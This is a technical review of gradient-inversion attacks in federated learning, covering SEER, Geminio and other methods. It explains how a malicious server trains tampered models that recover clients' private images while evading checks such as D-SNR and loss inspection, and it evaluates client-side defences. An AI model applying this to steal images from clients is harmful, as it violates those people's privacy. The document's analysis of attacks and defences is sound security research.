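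The fourth requirement follows from the client seeing the gradient before the server does. In Fishing and similar attacks, that gradient contains everything the server needs, so the server has "no informational advantage", as Garov and colleagues put it. The client can measure any dominance that the server can exploit. To hide from the client, an attack has to depend on something only the server knows.

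### The secret map in SEER

Garov and colleagues built the SEER attack to meet these requirements. In SEER, the server keeps a secret decoder with two parts. A linear map d compresses the client's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, and a reconstructor r turns that list into an image. The server trains both parts together with the shared model, using auxiliary data to imitate a client, and sends out only the shared model.

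Before training, the server chooses a property that usually picks out one image per batch, such as being the brightest or the reddest. Call that image x_rec and its gradient g_rec. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses. The nullification loss,

L_nul = Σ ‖d(gᵢ)‖², summed over every other image in the batch,

is small when the map sends the gradients of the other images to zero. The reconstruction loss,

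L_rec = ‖r(d(g_rec)) − x_rec‖²,

is small when the decoder returns the chosen image from its own gradient. The total is L_rec + αL_nul, where α sets the balance. The two terms pull against each other, since a map that sent every gradient to zero would make L_nul perfect and leave nothing to reconstruct.

During the attack the server never sees the individual gradients, only their sum (or their average, which differs by a known factor). This is why the map has to be linear. For a linear map, the output for a sum equals the sum of the outputs:

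d(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) = d(g₁) + d(g₂) + … + d(g_B) ≈ d(g_rec).

The server can therefore train on separate gradients and still apply the result to a sum of gradients. This would not work if, for example, d squared its inputs, because squaring the sum would produce cross terms between the images, and nullifying each image separately would not remove them.

A small example shows why D-SNR cannot detect this. Suppose a model has two weights and a batch has four images. The chosen image has gradient (4, 3), and the others have (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (5, 0). All four gradients have a norm of 5, so D-SNR is 1/3, the lowest score a batch of four can have. The gradients sum to (9, 3). If the secret map keeps only the second number, it returns 3, which comes entirely from the chosen image.

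In two dimensions a suspicious client could check each number in turn, but ResNet-18 has around 11 million weights, and the map can use any weighted combination of their gradients. Proving that an isolating combination exists would not help the client either. With 128 images and millions of weights, some combination almost always cancels the gradients of 127 images and keeps the gradient of the last, even for an honest model. SEER goes further by training a model for which one fixed map, chosen in advance, isolates the right image in batches that the server has never seen.

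SEER's objective has no term for D-SNR. Its D-SNR scores are low because it moves the isolation to a place that D-SNR does not measure, and Garov and colleagues found these scores indistinguishable from those of ordinary models. The objective also has no term for classification accuracy, so nothing in it keeps the tampered model good at its official task. Carletti and colleagues later used such changes in behaviour to detect SEER, by comparing the tampered model with an earlier one.

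The attack requires substantial but practical amounts of computation. Each tampered model for CIFAR images took less than seven days to train on a single data-centre GPU, and decoding a batch took under two seconds. For these small images, Garov and colleagues merged the map and the reconstructor into one linear layer, which uses only about 1.6% of the gradient's entries. To save memory, they also simplified the nullification loss, penalising at each step the average of the unwanted gradients and one picked at random, instead of every unwanted gradient.

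### How often SEER succeeds

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a single round of FedSGD and one client. The server used the standard training set as auxiliary data, and the client's batches came from the test set. Garov and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the recovered image scored above 19 decibels. On batches of 64 to 512 images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SEER succeeded for 88% to 99% of batches, with average scores between 23 and 31 decibels. Results did not decline steadily as batches grew.

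These percentages refer to batches, and SEER recovers one image from each. At a batch size of 512, the other 511 images stay private in that round, whereas the binning attack described earlier can recover most of a batch. The person whose image is recovered still loses their privacy, and SEER's selection rule makes this more likely to happen to some people than to others.

A fixed brightness threshold limits the success rate to about 1/e, or 37%, as in Fishing. SEER avoids this limit by targeting the brightest image in each batch, whatever its absolute brightness, which it can do because batch normalization links the examples within a batch. Under secure aggregation, that link exists only within each client's batch, so the server has to use a threshold again to choose between clients. With four or eight clients and 64 to 512 images in total, SEER succeeded for 41% to 53% of the combined CIFAR-10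 batches when it targeted bright images, and for up to 61% when it targeted dark ones. Secure aggregation evidently helps defend against SEER, although a large deployment would combine far more than eight clients.

The choice of property hardly limits the attacker. With batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, SEER succeeded on 80% of batches when it targeted the image with the strongest horizontal edges, and on 97.5% when it ranked images by their response to a filter of random numbers. A client that tried to guess the secret property and look for its effects would have an unlimited number of properties to check.

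The auxiliary dataset can be small and need not closely match the client's data. With only 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle pictures, the server succeeded for 81% of batches. When the server trained on CIFAR-10 and the client held medical photographs of skin conditions, SEER recovered an image from 98% of batches after a simple brightness correction. SEER was more sensitive to a wrong guess about the batch size. A model trained for batches of 128 succeeded for 94% of batches of that size, 67.5% of batches of 256 and 42% of batches of 64.

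Garov and colleagues also tested SEER on larger images. On 100 batches of 64 ImageNet images, it succeeded for 82% of the batches, at an average of 21.9 decibels, and some of the recovered images were clear enough to identify individual people. Training took 14 days on one GPU. They tested only one property and one batch size at this resolution, so there is less evidence than for CIFAR.

### Strength against detectability

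Garov and colleagues then compared SEER with three earlier attacks on 100 batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images from a single client. Two were Fishing, at four strengths, and a hand-built attack by Zhang and colleagues that passes the image through the convolutional layers. The third was *LOKI* (2023), which gives each client its own convolutional filters so that the clients' gradients stay separate even after secure aggregation. They counted a batch as detected if its D-SNR exceeded 5 or if the model failed the T-SNR check. A D-SNR of 5 means one example accounts for at least five-sixths of the total gradient norm in some layer.

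| Attack | Successful | Successful and undetected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fishing, strongest setting | 77% | 4% |
| Fishing, second strongest | 63% | 8% |
| Fishing, third strongest | 52% | 4% |
| Fishing, weakest setting | 8% | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5% | 0% |
| LOKI | 100% | 0% |
| SEER | 90% | 90% |

LOKI's reconstructions were almost exact, but it depends on an altered architecture, and its filters have a practically infinite T-SNR. The pass-through attack by Zhang and colleagues reconstructed images poorly, even ignoring detection. Realistic networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, so only a coarse version reaches the layer under attack.

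The Fishing rows show the trade-off most clearly. At the strongest setting, the checks caught 73 of the 77 successful attacks. Weakening the attack made it succeed far less often and barely helped it avoid detection. The rise from 4% to 8% is four batches out of 100 and could easily be chance. The images from undetected Fishing attacks averaged between 13.7 and 17.1 decibels, below the 19 that counted as success, so most of the undetected attacks had failed. Each test batch contained images of a single class, which suits Fishing, and SEER had no special training for this setting.

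Still, the comparison does not settle whether an attack based on suppression could pass D-SNR. Garov and colleagues weakened Fishing by turning down a single parameter. They did not test an adaptive attacker, which would search over all the weights for the best reconstruction that stays under the threshold. Against such an attacker, they rely on the argument about informational advantage. That argument is persuasive for the kind of dominance that D-SNR measures, but weaker for the cancellation of opposite gradients, which D-SNR overlooks.

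"Undetected" in the table means only that D-SNR and T-SNR did not detect the attack. T-SNR detects copying filters, which SEER does not use, so SEER was certain to pass it. Garov and colleagues designed SEER with gradient inspection in mind, and chose the threshold of 5 based on their own earlier measurements. A stricter threshold would probably not help, because SEER's scores overlap with those of ordinary models, and any threshold low enough to flag SEER would also flag ordinary models. The 90% figure is therefore strong evidence that a trained attack can defeat these two checks, but it provides no evidence about checks that compare the model's behaviour over time or examine its losses. Garov and colleagues saw no clear way to detect SEER at the time, but they expected that better techniques might do so, and called principled detection by clients the most promising way forward.

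### A cruder attack that also passes

Wang and Li found that D-SNR can miss attacks far less subtle than SEER. They applied Robbing the Fed to a ResNet-18, inserting a layer of 128 neurons with identical weights. The identical weights are obvious in a plot of the layer, yet D-SNR stayed close to zero in every layer they monitored, both before and after the attack, but it jumped from 0.0271 to infinity under Fishing.

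Wang and Li's main explanation is that Robbing the Fed, which introduced the binning method, does not make any single example dominate the gradient. In the earlier illustration of binning, the three examples activated one, two and three neurons respectively. If their inputs have the same length and every neuron is equally sensitive, their gradient norms are in the ratio 1 : √2 : √3. The layer's D-SNR is then 1.73/2.41, or about 0.72, although the server recovers all three examples exactly. With 64 examples spread evenly over 64 neurons, the score drops to about 0.02, which is what an honest model might produce. Wang and Li also suggest that the calculation may have left out the inserted layer, but by this arithmetic including it would have made no difference.

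This weakens Garov and colleagues' broader claim about which attacks are detectable. It does not contradict them directly, since they proposed D-SNR for attacks that suppress gradients and expected clients to catch inserted layers by other means. A 2023 version of their paper said that "most" earlier attacks were detectable. The version published in 2024 changed this to "all" and extended the claim to future attacks built on the same two principles. They argued that an attack based on gradient division must either add a layer or alter the network by hand in ways that show in the weights.

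Scale-MIA, which appeared within months of the original paper, is a test of that reasoning. It uses binning without a new layer or copying filters, so it contains nothing for T-SNR to detect, and by the arithmetic above D-SNR should stay low as well. As Garov and colleagues predicted, a client can still detect the attack from the weights, but only by running a test such as Algorithm 1.

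## Loss inspection and the claim that an attacker can train around it

A client computes the loss of each example in its batch before it computes a gradient. In per-sample loss inspection, the client checks those losses for unusual values before sending anything. The check adds almost no computation, and its simplest form needs no trusted earlier model. Shan and colleagues described it in the paper that introduced their attack, Geminio, and found that it exposed the attack on a test batch. They then argued that an attacker could train the tampered model to keep the losses down. The argument is plausible, but the paper contains very little evidence for it.

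### Searching a client's data with a sentence

Fishing can isolate a picture from a chosen class, and SEER can isolate the brightest or reddest picture in a batch. Geminio lets the attacker describe the wanted pictures in ordinary language, and the description need not relate to the network's task. In one of Shan and colleagues' tests, the network classified facial expressions, and the attacker asked for a "Person with beard and glasses". Four people in the batch wore glasses, and Geminio recovered the two who also had beards. In another test, the query "any car?" recovered a photograph of a monkey sitting on a red car, although the car was at the edge of the picture.

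The server prepares the attack with a vision-language model, a pretrained network that turns images and text into lists of numbers, so that an image and a fitting description get similar lists. Shan and colleagues used CLIP. The server compares each auxiliary image x with the query to get a similarity score s(x). A softmax then turns a batch of these scores into shares α(x), one per image, that sum to 1. Scores of 4, 1 and 1, for example, give shares of about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05.

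The server trains the tampered model to minimise

Σ L(x) (1 − α(x)), summed over the auxiliary batch,

where L(x) is the model's loss on image x. In the example, the matching image has a weight of 0.09 and the other two have weights of 0.95. Training therefore pushes the losses of the other two down and does little to reduce the loss of the match. An untrained network starts with a high loss on everything, so the result is a model that does well on all pictures except those that fit the query. The published objective also divides the sum by a normalising term, which Shan and colleagues say drives the losses of matching pictures up. (As printed, the term repeats the sum it divides, which would make the whole expression constant, so their description is a better guide here than their formula.)

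When the client runs this model on private data, images that fit the query produce large losses and large gradients. The batch gradient is then close to the sum of those few gradients, and the server uses an existing search method to reconstruct the images from it.

Shan and colleagues trained the model on the loss instead of on gradient sizes, because the gradient calculation involves second derivatives and is, in their words, "highly unstable". They assumed that the size of an example's gradient is proportional to its loss. Because of this choice, a client can detect Geminio from its losses.

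The attack takes little preparation. Processing the ImageNet auxiliary images took about seven minutes, and training a tampered model for each new query took less than eight, whereas SEER's ImageNet model took 14 days. The auxiliary images need no labels, because the vision-language model can predict them. The images also don't have to show exactly what the attacker is looking for. For the query "red carpet", according to Shan and colleagues, some red objects and some carpets are enough.

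### What counts as a recovered picture

Shan and colleagues used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 to measure how well Geminio finds the images an attacker asks for. Each image has one of 100 detailed labels, such as "dolphin", and one of 20 broad ones, such as "aquatic mammals". The network learned the broad labels, and the attacker used each detailed label as a query. Recall is the share of matching images that the attack recovers, and precision is the share of recovered images that match. With batches of 256, recall averaged 64.96% and precision 65.67%. Only one image in 100 matches any given query, so selecting images at random would give a precision of about 1%. A simpler attack, which gave wrong labels to matching auxiliary images to raise their loss, was almost useless on batches larger than eight.

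In these figures, Shan and colleagues counted an image as recovered if its gradient in the output layer had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the average gradient of the batch. This test measures whether the image dominates the gradient and doesn't involve examining a reconstructed image. They took it from Wen and colleagues but lowered the threshold from 0.95, which they considered too strict because they had seen reconstructions succeed even below 0.90. They left a more principled measure to future work.

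A simplified case shows how much dominance the test requires. Suppose the gradients of all 256 images are perpendicular to one another, and 255 of them have length 1. The sum of those 255 has a length of √255, or about 16. The remaining image reaches a cosine of 0.90 if its gradient has a length of about 33. Its D-SNR is then 33/255, or about 0.13, far below the detection threshold of 5 used by Garov and colleagues. By this arithmetic, Geminio can make one image's gradient dominate a large batch without triggering a client's D-SNR check. Carletti and colleagues also consider D-SNR inadequate against Geminio.

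The cosine test is less informative when several images match a query. A batch of 256 contains between two and three matching images per query on average. If two of them had perpendicular gradients of equal length, each would have a cosine of only 0.71 with their average, and neither would count as recovered. A recall of 65% is therefore possible only if several matching images in a batch often pass the test together, which requires their output-layer gradients to point in similar directions. They probably do, because images with the same detailed label also share a broad one. But Guo and colleagues found that images with similar gradients are harder to reconstruct, so some of the reconstructions counted as recovered images might be blends of several.

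Separate tests suggest that this is a limited problem. Shan and colleagues varied the number of matching images in batches of 256 and measured picture quality with LPIPS. Quality stayed stable up to 16 matches and then worsened quickly. They attribute the decline to the limits of the search method they used. The attacker therefore does best with a specific query. These results, like the recall and precision above, are for the ordinary version of Geminio, which isn't designed to hide its losses.

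### The test on eight images

Geminio, Fishing and GradFilt all magnify the gradients of their targets by making the model do badly on them. Shan and colleagues reasoned that a client could notice this, and examined the losses of the first eight pictures in a batch from the ImageNet class "sombrero". The three attacks produced different patterns:

- Fishing isolated the sixth picture, whose loss was far above the others.
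- GradFilt raised the loss of all eight pictures to 1,000, because all of them belonged to the class it targeted.
- Geminio, with the query "human faces", raised the loss of the first two pictures, which showed faces, and left the rest small.

Almost any limit on the loss would catch GradFilt, because a loss of 1,000 is extremely high. Classification models usually use cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true label. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9 on every picture. A loss of 1,000 would require p to be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero.

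The test shows that all three attacks leave a trace that the client can see. But Shan and colleagues proposed no threshold and reported no detection or false-alarm rate, so the test does not show how reliably a client could act on that trace. A wrong label or an unusual picture can also cause a single high loss without an attack, so Wen and colleagues' doubts about inspecting individual gradients apply to losses too.

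### What supports the adaptive version

After reporting this test, Shan and colleagues write that "an advanced adversary could conduct an adaptive attack to suppress the loss values" while training the malicious model. They refer to a variant called "Geminio-adaptive" in a figure based on the same sombrero batch. In their conclusion, they state the claim more firmly, using "can" instead of "could".

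The published evidence for the claim is that sentence and one illustrated batch. The paper does not give the adaptive variant's objective or report its recall, precision or LPIPS scores. The supplement covers six other subjects, including how Geminio performs with different batch sizes and longer queries, but not the variant. Shan and colleagues made the claim in almost the same words in their November 2024 preprint, and the October 2025 conference version added no evidence for it.

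The guide to Shan and colleagues' public code also does not mention an adaptive variant of the attack or an option for suppressing losses. It lists ready-made tampered models for five queries, such as "Any jewelry?" and "Any guns?", and scripts for training new ones and reconstructing images. Carletti and colleagues later tested a four-part loss check, but only against this published version of the attack.

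One batch can show that the adapted attack is possible, but not how often it finds the right pictures or how good its reconstructions are on average. A client would need both figures. The case for the adaptive attack therefore rests mostly on theory, which favours the attacker more than Shan and colleagues' own account suggests.

### Loss and gradient size

With cross-entropy, gradient size is proportional to loss only when the loss is small. Shan and colleagues treat the two as proportional in general. If that were true, an attacker who cut a picture's loss from 10 to 3 would also shrink its gradient by 70%, and suppressing losses would badly weaken the attack.

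To see why, write z for the score that the network gives the true label before the softmax. The loss is

L = −z + ln(sum of e^score over all labels),

and its rate of change with z is p − 1. The gradient at this output therefore has size 1 − p, which can never exceed 1. (Including the outputs for the other labels makes the total at most √2 times larger.) Since L = −ln p, the size can also be written as 1 − e^(−L), which gives the following values:

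| Loss | Probability of the true label, p | Gradient size at the output, 1 − p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |

Cutting the loss from 10 to 3 reduces the output gradient by only 5%, because once the model is confidently wrong about a picture, making it more wrong adds almost nothing to the gradient. A loss of 0.01, however, gives a gradient about a hundredth as large as a loss of 10 does. An example with only a moderate loss can therefore dominate the batch's gradient when the other losses are tiny.

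In the simplified batch of 256, the target's gradient had to be 33 times as long as each of the others to dominate. If gradient length were exactly 1 − p, a target with a loss of 10 would dominate when the other pictures had losses below about 0.031. With a target loss of 3, that limit would fall only to about 0.029. Even a target loss of 0.5, which means the model gives the true label a probability of 61%, would be enough if the others stayed below 0.012. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and were not measured on Geminio, which may not reach such low losses on private pictures it has never seen.

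Research on faster training provides some experimental support. In *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) sought to focus training on the examples that change a network most, which are those with the largest gradients. They tested two estimates of gradient size that take little computation, the loss and the gradient at the output. At regular intervals while training an image network on CIFAR-100, they compared both estimates with the true gradient sizes of 1,024 images. The output gradient tracked the true sizes almost perfectly, with a total squared error of 0.002. The loss had an error of 0.017 and correlated with gradient size only where gradients were very small. This matches the formula, because 1 − e^(−L) is close to L when L is small and levels off when L is large.

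The gradient for a deeper layer, however, is the output gradient multiplied by the weights and activations in between, and then by the layer's own input. The activations and the input can differ between pictures, so two pictures with the same loss can have gradients of different lengths. Katharopoulos and Fleuret use an upper bound on the length, which they get by multiplying the output gradient by a single factor large enough for every example and layer. They argue that the differences between examples are usually minor, because standard ways of setting initial weights and normalising activations even them out.

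That reasoning applies to networks from an honest server. A malicious server chooses every weight and need not keep the factors even. It might train a model in which the target's gradient grows as it passes through the deeper layers while its loss stays ordinary. But training on gradients is unstable, which is why Geminio avoids it, and Shan and colleagues do not say whether their adaptive variant does it. The table above is a reasonable guide for attacks that still steer gradients through the loss.

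### Ceilings and spread

The simplest loss check is a fixed ceiling: the client refuses to send an update if any loss exceeds a set value. Arithmetic on four batches of 64 pictures, in a task with 100 classes, suggests that this is a weak test. In the first batch, an honest untrained model guesses evenly, so every loss is 4.6. In each of the others, 63 pictures have a loss of 0.01 and one target has a higher loss. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the losses divided by their mean, and the last column is the largest share of the total 1 − p that comes from a single picture.

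| Batch | Largest loss | Spread | Largest share of output gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 4.6 | 0 | 2% |
| Target loss of 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 61% |
| Target loss of 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 60% |
| Target loss of 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 39% |

A loss ceiling of 4 would catch the crudest attack but miss the two subtler ones. It would also wrongly flag the untrained model, in which no picture dominates. The client could not fix this by moving the ceiling, because any value low enough to catch a target loss of 3 would reject honest models throughout the early rounds, when most losses are high.

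The spread of the losses tracks the danger much more closely than the largest loss does. When the attacker cuts the target's loss from 10 to 3, the largest loss falls by 70%, but the spread falls only from 7.5 to 6.5. An attacker can therefore train to stay under a ceiling on the loss without weakening the attack much. To bring the spread down to an ordinary level, the attacker would have to move the target's loss and the other losses closer together. At least at the output, this also reduces the target's share of the gradient, which the attack depends on.

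Checking the spread of the losses can also fail. In the sombrero test, GradFilt gave every picture a loss of 1,000, so the spread was zero. A client whose pictures all belong to one class would miss the attack unless it also set a ceiling on the loss. A ceiling as high as 100 would catch GradFilt without interfering with ordinary training.

An untampered model can also produce a wide spread of losses. An overfitted model of the kind Garov and colleagues described may have losses near 0.01 on almost the whole batch and a loss of 3 on one picture it gets wrong. These numbers match the third row of the table, so no test based on the losses alone could distinguish this model from a tampered one. One way to distinguish them is to compare the losses with those of a trusted earlier model, as Carletti and colleagues do.

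In ordinary networks, a large gradient usually comes with a high loss. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) compared the two for the first 20,000 examples during training and found that examples with high gradients also had high losses in every dataset. But in a text dataset, some examples with high losses had very small gradients. A client that inspects losses should therefore expect some false alarms from examples whose small gradients reveal little, as well as from honest mistakes.

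The client can avoid some of these problems by inspecting 1 − p, or the whole output gradient, instead of the raw loss. A mislabelled picture with a loss of 50 greatly widens the spread of the losses, but it contributes hardly more to the gradient than a picture with a loss of 5, because 1 − p is close to 1 for both. This check adds negligible computation, since the client already has the probabilities. *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (2023) uses the size of the output gradient to choose training examples, and says that calculating it takes extremely little computation for classification.

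Even this improved check can detect only attacks that make their targets stand out at the model's output. SEER's secret map can work without one picture having a much higher loss than the rest, so a client looking for SEER would have to examine something other than the spread of losses within a single batch.

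## The case that comparison with an earlier model exposes trained attacks

In a simulated training run, accuracy on the victim's own 64 examples collapsed when the server replaced an honest model at round 150 with one modified using SEER or Geminio. Carletti and colleagues built two client-side checks on this observation. They argue that a model trained for extraction behaves differently from the client's previous model on the client's data. The client can measure that difference even if the new model's weights and gradients look normal on their own.

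The collapse is unsurprising because the SEER objective of Garov and colleagues has no term for accuracy, and Geminio's trains the model to do badly on the pictures the attacker wants. In both cases the attacker starts from a working model, or claims to, and sends out one that no longer does the agreed task well.

D-SNR misses this because it is computed from only one version of the model. It is also a ratio, so the overall size of the gradients doesn't affect it. If every gradient norm fell from 4 to 0.2, the score would stay the same, but a client that had stored the earlier norms would detect the drop.

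Wang and Li also look for change, but their trial run only follows the model through a few training steps after the client receives it. It therefore cannot show whether the model was already much worse than an earlier version when it arrived. They also consider trained attacks impractical, whereas Carletti and colleagues designed these two checks specifically for SEER and Geminio.

### The earlier model as a baseline

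The client runs its trusted earlier model and the newly received model on its whole local dataset and records every example's loss under both.

Having a baseline solves the problem of the overfitted honest model, whose losses alone can look just like an attack. If the earlier model had the same losses, nothing has changed and the client has no reason to suspect tampering. (The gradient may still leak, so a client worried about leakage from honest models would want D-SNR as well.)

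An honest new model will often do somewhat worse on a client's data than the baseline, which is the client's own copy. That copy has just been fitted to the client's data, while the new model combines updates from many clients whose data may be quite different. A useful check has to tolerate this ordinary worsening and still detect the kind an attack causes.

The comparison also assumes that the client's earlier copy of the model can be trusted. If the server tampered with the model in the previous round and the client missed it, that copy is derived from a tampered model, and the comparison measures the distance between two bad models.

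### Four checks on the losses

Algorithm 2 summarises the two sets of losses and compares them in four ways. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the earlier losses. The 95th percentile is the value that 95% of the losses fall below, and the relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Check | Condition for an alarm | Standard threshold | Conservative threshold |
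| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme maximum | The largest new loss is above a ceiling, and its ratio to the largest earlier loss is above a limit | 10, and a ratio of 10 | 25, and a ratio of 20 |
| Share of outliers | The share of examples with a new loss above μ + 3σ exceeds a limit | 10% | 50% |
| 95th percentile | The ratio of the new value to the earlier one exceeds a limit | 3 | 3 |
| Relative spread | The ratio of the new value to the earlier one exceeds a limit | 1.5 | 2 |

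The client abandons the round if at least two of the four conditions hold. Carletti and colleagues require two so that a single odd statistic does not stop training.

The first check targets attacks like Geminio, which push the losses of matching pictures far above the rest. The second checks for many examples moving into a previously rare range, and the third measures how far the upper end of the losses has moved. The fourth responds when the losses become more uneven relative to their average. This measure is close to the measure of spread that worked best in the arithmetic on per-sample loss inspection.

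A hypothetical client has eight examples. Under the earlier model, their losses were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so μ is 0.5, σ is about 0.19 and the outlier limit μ + 3σ is about 1.06. Under the new model, six of the examples have a loss of 0.05 and the other two have a loss of 12. The last column of the table shows a milder version in which the two high losses are 3.

| Statistic | Earlier model | High losses of 12 | High losses of 3 |
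| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest loss | 0.8 | 12 | 3 |
| Share above 1.06 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 95th percentile | 0.77 | 12 | 3 |
| Relative spread | 0.37 | 1.70 | 1.62 |

When the high losses are 12, all four checks raise an alarm. The largest loss is above 10 and 15 times the earlier maximum. A quarter of the examples are outliers, above the limit of a tenth. The 95th percentile has grown almost 16-fold and the relative spread 4.6-fold.

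With high losses of 3, the first check no longer raises an alarm, because 3 is below the ceiling and only 3.75 times the earlier maximum. The other three still do, because the share of outliers is the same as with losses of 12, and the 95th percentile and relative spread are 3.9 and 4.3 times their earlier values. Lowering the targets' losses from 12 to 3 therefore gets an attacker past a fixed ceiling but not past this rule. Even with the conservative thresholds, the third and fourth checks would catch both versions.

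This example makes detection easier in one respect, because two of its eight pictures are targets. Most of the attacks that Carletti and colleagues simulated used batches of 64. In a batch that size, the second check needs at least seven outliers, and the 95th percentile does not move if three or fewer pictures have high losses. When an attack targets a single picture, the client therefore needs both the first and fourth checks to reach two alarms. An attacker can then again avoid detection by keeping the loss under a ceiling, which is the easiest of the four checks to satisfy. A client could partly fix this by also checking the largest share of the output gradient that comes from one picture.

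The first check also contributes little early in training. An untrained model with 100 classes has a loss of about 4.6. If the client's baseline is close to that, the largest new loss would have to exceed about 46 for the ratio to exceed 10.

### How an honest model can set off the loss checks

The conditions that trigger these checks can also occur without an attack. Suppose an honest server sends a new model that quadruples all the losses in the example, so that they now run from 0.8 to 3.2. The relative spread is unchanged, so no picture stands out more than before. But seven of the eight losses are now above 1.06 and the 95th percentile is four times as large, so the second and third checks raise an alarm and the client abandons the round.

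The loss can rise fourfold without the model becoming much worse. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of 99% for the true label, and a loss of 0.1 to about 90%. A client that has trained hard on a few dozen examples may have a baseline near 0.01. An honest model that is a little less confident about those examples, giving their true labels about 90%, then has a loss ten times as high.

Only the first check guards against this, because it requires a high loss as well as a large ratio. The conservative settings help when the rise affects fewer than half of the examples, but they leave the 95th-percentile threshold at 3. Adding a minimum loss to the third check would probably remove many of these alarms, but Carletti and colleagues did not test that change.

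### Gradients that shrink

A client checking for Geminio would naturally start with the losses. For SEER, Carletti and colleagues added Algorithm 3, which tests for a drop in gradient norms. In their plots, an earlier honest model and an honest update produced large, varied norms, while a SEER model's norms were small and almost constant.

The client computes the gradient of every example under both models and takes the norm of each. Let m be the mean of these norms and s their standard deviation, with subscripts for the earlier and new models. The algorithm calculates two relative reductions,

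r_mean = (m_old − m_new) / m_old and r_spread = (s_old − s_new) / s_old,

and applies three conditions with the standard thresholds:

- The mean has fallen by more than half (r_mean > 0.5).
- The spread has fallen by more than a fifth (r_spread > 0.2).
- The new mean is less than a tenth of the earlier one (m_new < 0.1 m_old).

The client abandons the round if at least two of the conditions hold. The third condition implies the first, because a mean that has dropped below a tenth of its earlier value has also fallen by more than half. The client therefore abandons the round if the mean has fallen by more than 90%, or if the mean has fallen by more than half and the spread by more than a fifth. The conservative thresholds, which require falls of 80% and 40%, simplify in the same way.

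For example, suppose the earlier norms have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. A new model with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.9 passes, because the mean has fallen by 60% but the standard deviation by only 10%. If the standard deviation were 0.6, the client would reject the model. It would also reject any model with a mean of 0.3, whatever the standard deviation.

The spread condition seldom matters in practice. If all the gradients shrink by the same factor, their mean and standard deviation also shrink by that factor. The condition protects only models whose gradients have become smaller on average but remain about as varied.

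Honest training also shrinks gradients, because a model that fits its data has less to correct. Using the client's earlier copy as the baseline limits the false alarms this causes. That copy has already been fitted to the client's data, so its gradients on that data are already fairly small, and a merged model will produce larger gradients more often than it will produce gradients less than half the size.

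A client could make the check more specific by looking at losses and gradients together. An honest model with small gradients usually has small losses too, but the SEER model had small gradients and poor accuracy. With cross-entropy loss, a badly wrong prediction produces a near-maximum gradient at the output, so the small overall gradient must come from the weights and activations further back. Carletti and colleagues run the two algorithms separately and do not test for this combination.

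### Whether SEER needs small gradients

Carletti and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to SEER's joint training, in which the shared model adapts to make the gradients easy for the decoder to invert. They conclude that their checks detect effects inherent in the attacks, not artifacts of a particular configuration.

For SEER's gradients, the published objective does not support such a strong conclusion. Its two losses, reconstruction and nullification, depend on the gradient g only through d(g), the output of the secret linear map. If every gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size and the map multiplies by ten times as much, d(g) and both losses stay the same. The objective therefore does not require gradients of any particular size. Shrinking them may just be an easy way to suppress the unwanted pictures, since smaller gradients lower the nullification loss when the map stays fixed.

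The trace that Algorithm 2 checks for in Geminio is harder to remove. Pictures that match the query must have higher losses than the others to dominate the gradient, so Geminio inevitably makes the losses somewhat uneven. Accuracy need not collapse overall, because the objective penalizes high losses on every picture that doesn't match.

As published, both attacks leave traces, but there is much better evidence that they can't avoid uneven losses than that they can't avoid small gradients or low accuracy.

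### The experiment

Carletti and colleagues tested their three algorithms together against two hand-built attacks, the binning attack and MKOR, and two trained ones, SEER and Geminio. They simulated a federation of 10 institutions over 200 rounds and one of 100 devices over 100 rounds. They used five image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

Some clients held many examples of a given class and others few, which makes the test harder because an honest merged model suits each client less well. A random 20% of the clients served as victims and received smaller datasets. The server behaved honestly except in chosen attack rounds, when it sent the tampered model to the victims and the ordinary one to everybody else. The attacks came early in training, midway through, and after the model had converged.

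The set-up favoured the attacker in several respects. The server used the full test set of each collection as its auxiliary data, whereas a real attacker would need a large sample closely resembling the clients' pictures. Carletti and colleagues ran the code released by each attack's designers with its original settings, and used the network and training protocol (FedSGD or FedAvg) from the original paper. They averaged SEER's results over three secret properties and used a query for each class with Geminio.

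The detection rate was 1.000 in all 22 combinations of attack, data and federation size, averaged over ten runs of each. The false-alarm rates, with the standard thresholds, varied more:

| Attack | Data | False-alarm rate, 10 clients | False-alarm rate, 100 clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binning | CIFAR-10 | 0.339 | 0.001 |
| Binning | Fashion-MNIST | 0.243 | 0.001 |
| Binning | Tiny ImageNet | 0.000 | 0.000 |
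| MKOR | Fashion-MNIST | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MKOR | MNIST | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| SEER | CIFAR-10 | 0.073 | 0.009 |
| SEER | CIFAR-100 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| SEER | Tiny ImageNet | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Geminio | CIFAR-10 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Geminio | CIFAR-100 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Geminio | Tiny ImageNet | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Most of these false-positive rates are excellent. At 0.001, a client would refuse one honest model in a thousand. But at 0.339, a client that took part in all 200 rounds would refuse about 68 honest models, which is too many for the check to be practical.

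The conservative thresholds lowered the two worst false-alarm rates, which come mainly from the loss checks, from 0.339 to 0.041 and from 0.243 to 0.037, while the detection rate stayed close to 1. A rate of 0.041 still means about eight false alarms in 200 rounds. If the server attacked a client once in those 200 rounds, only about one alarm in nine would be real.

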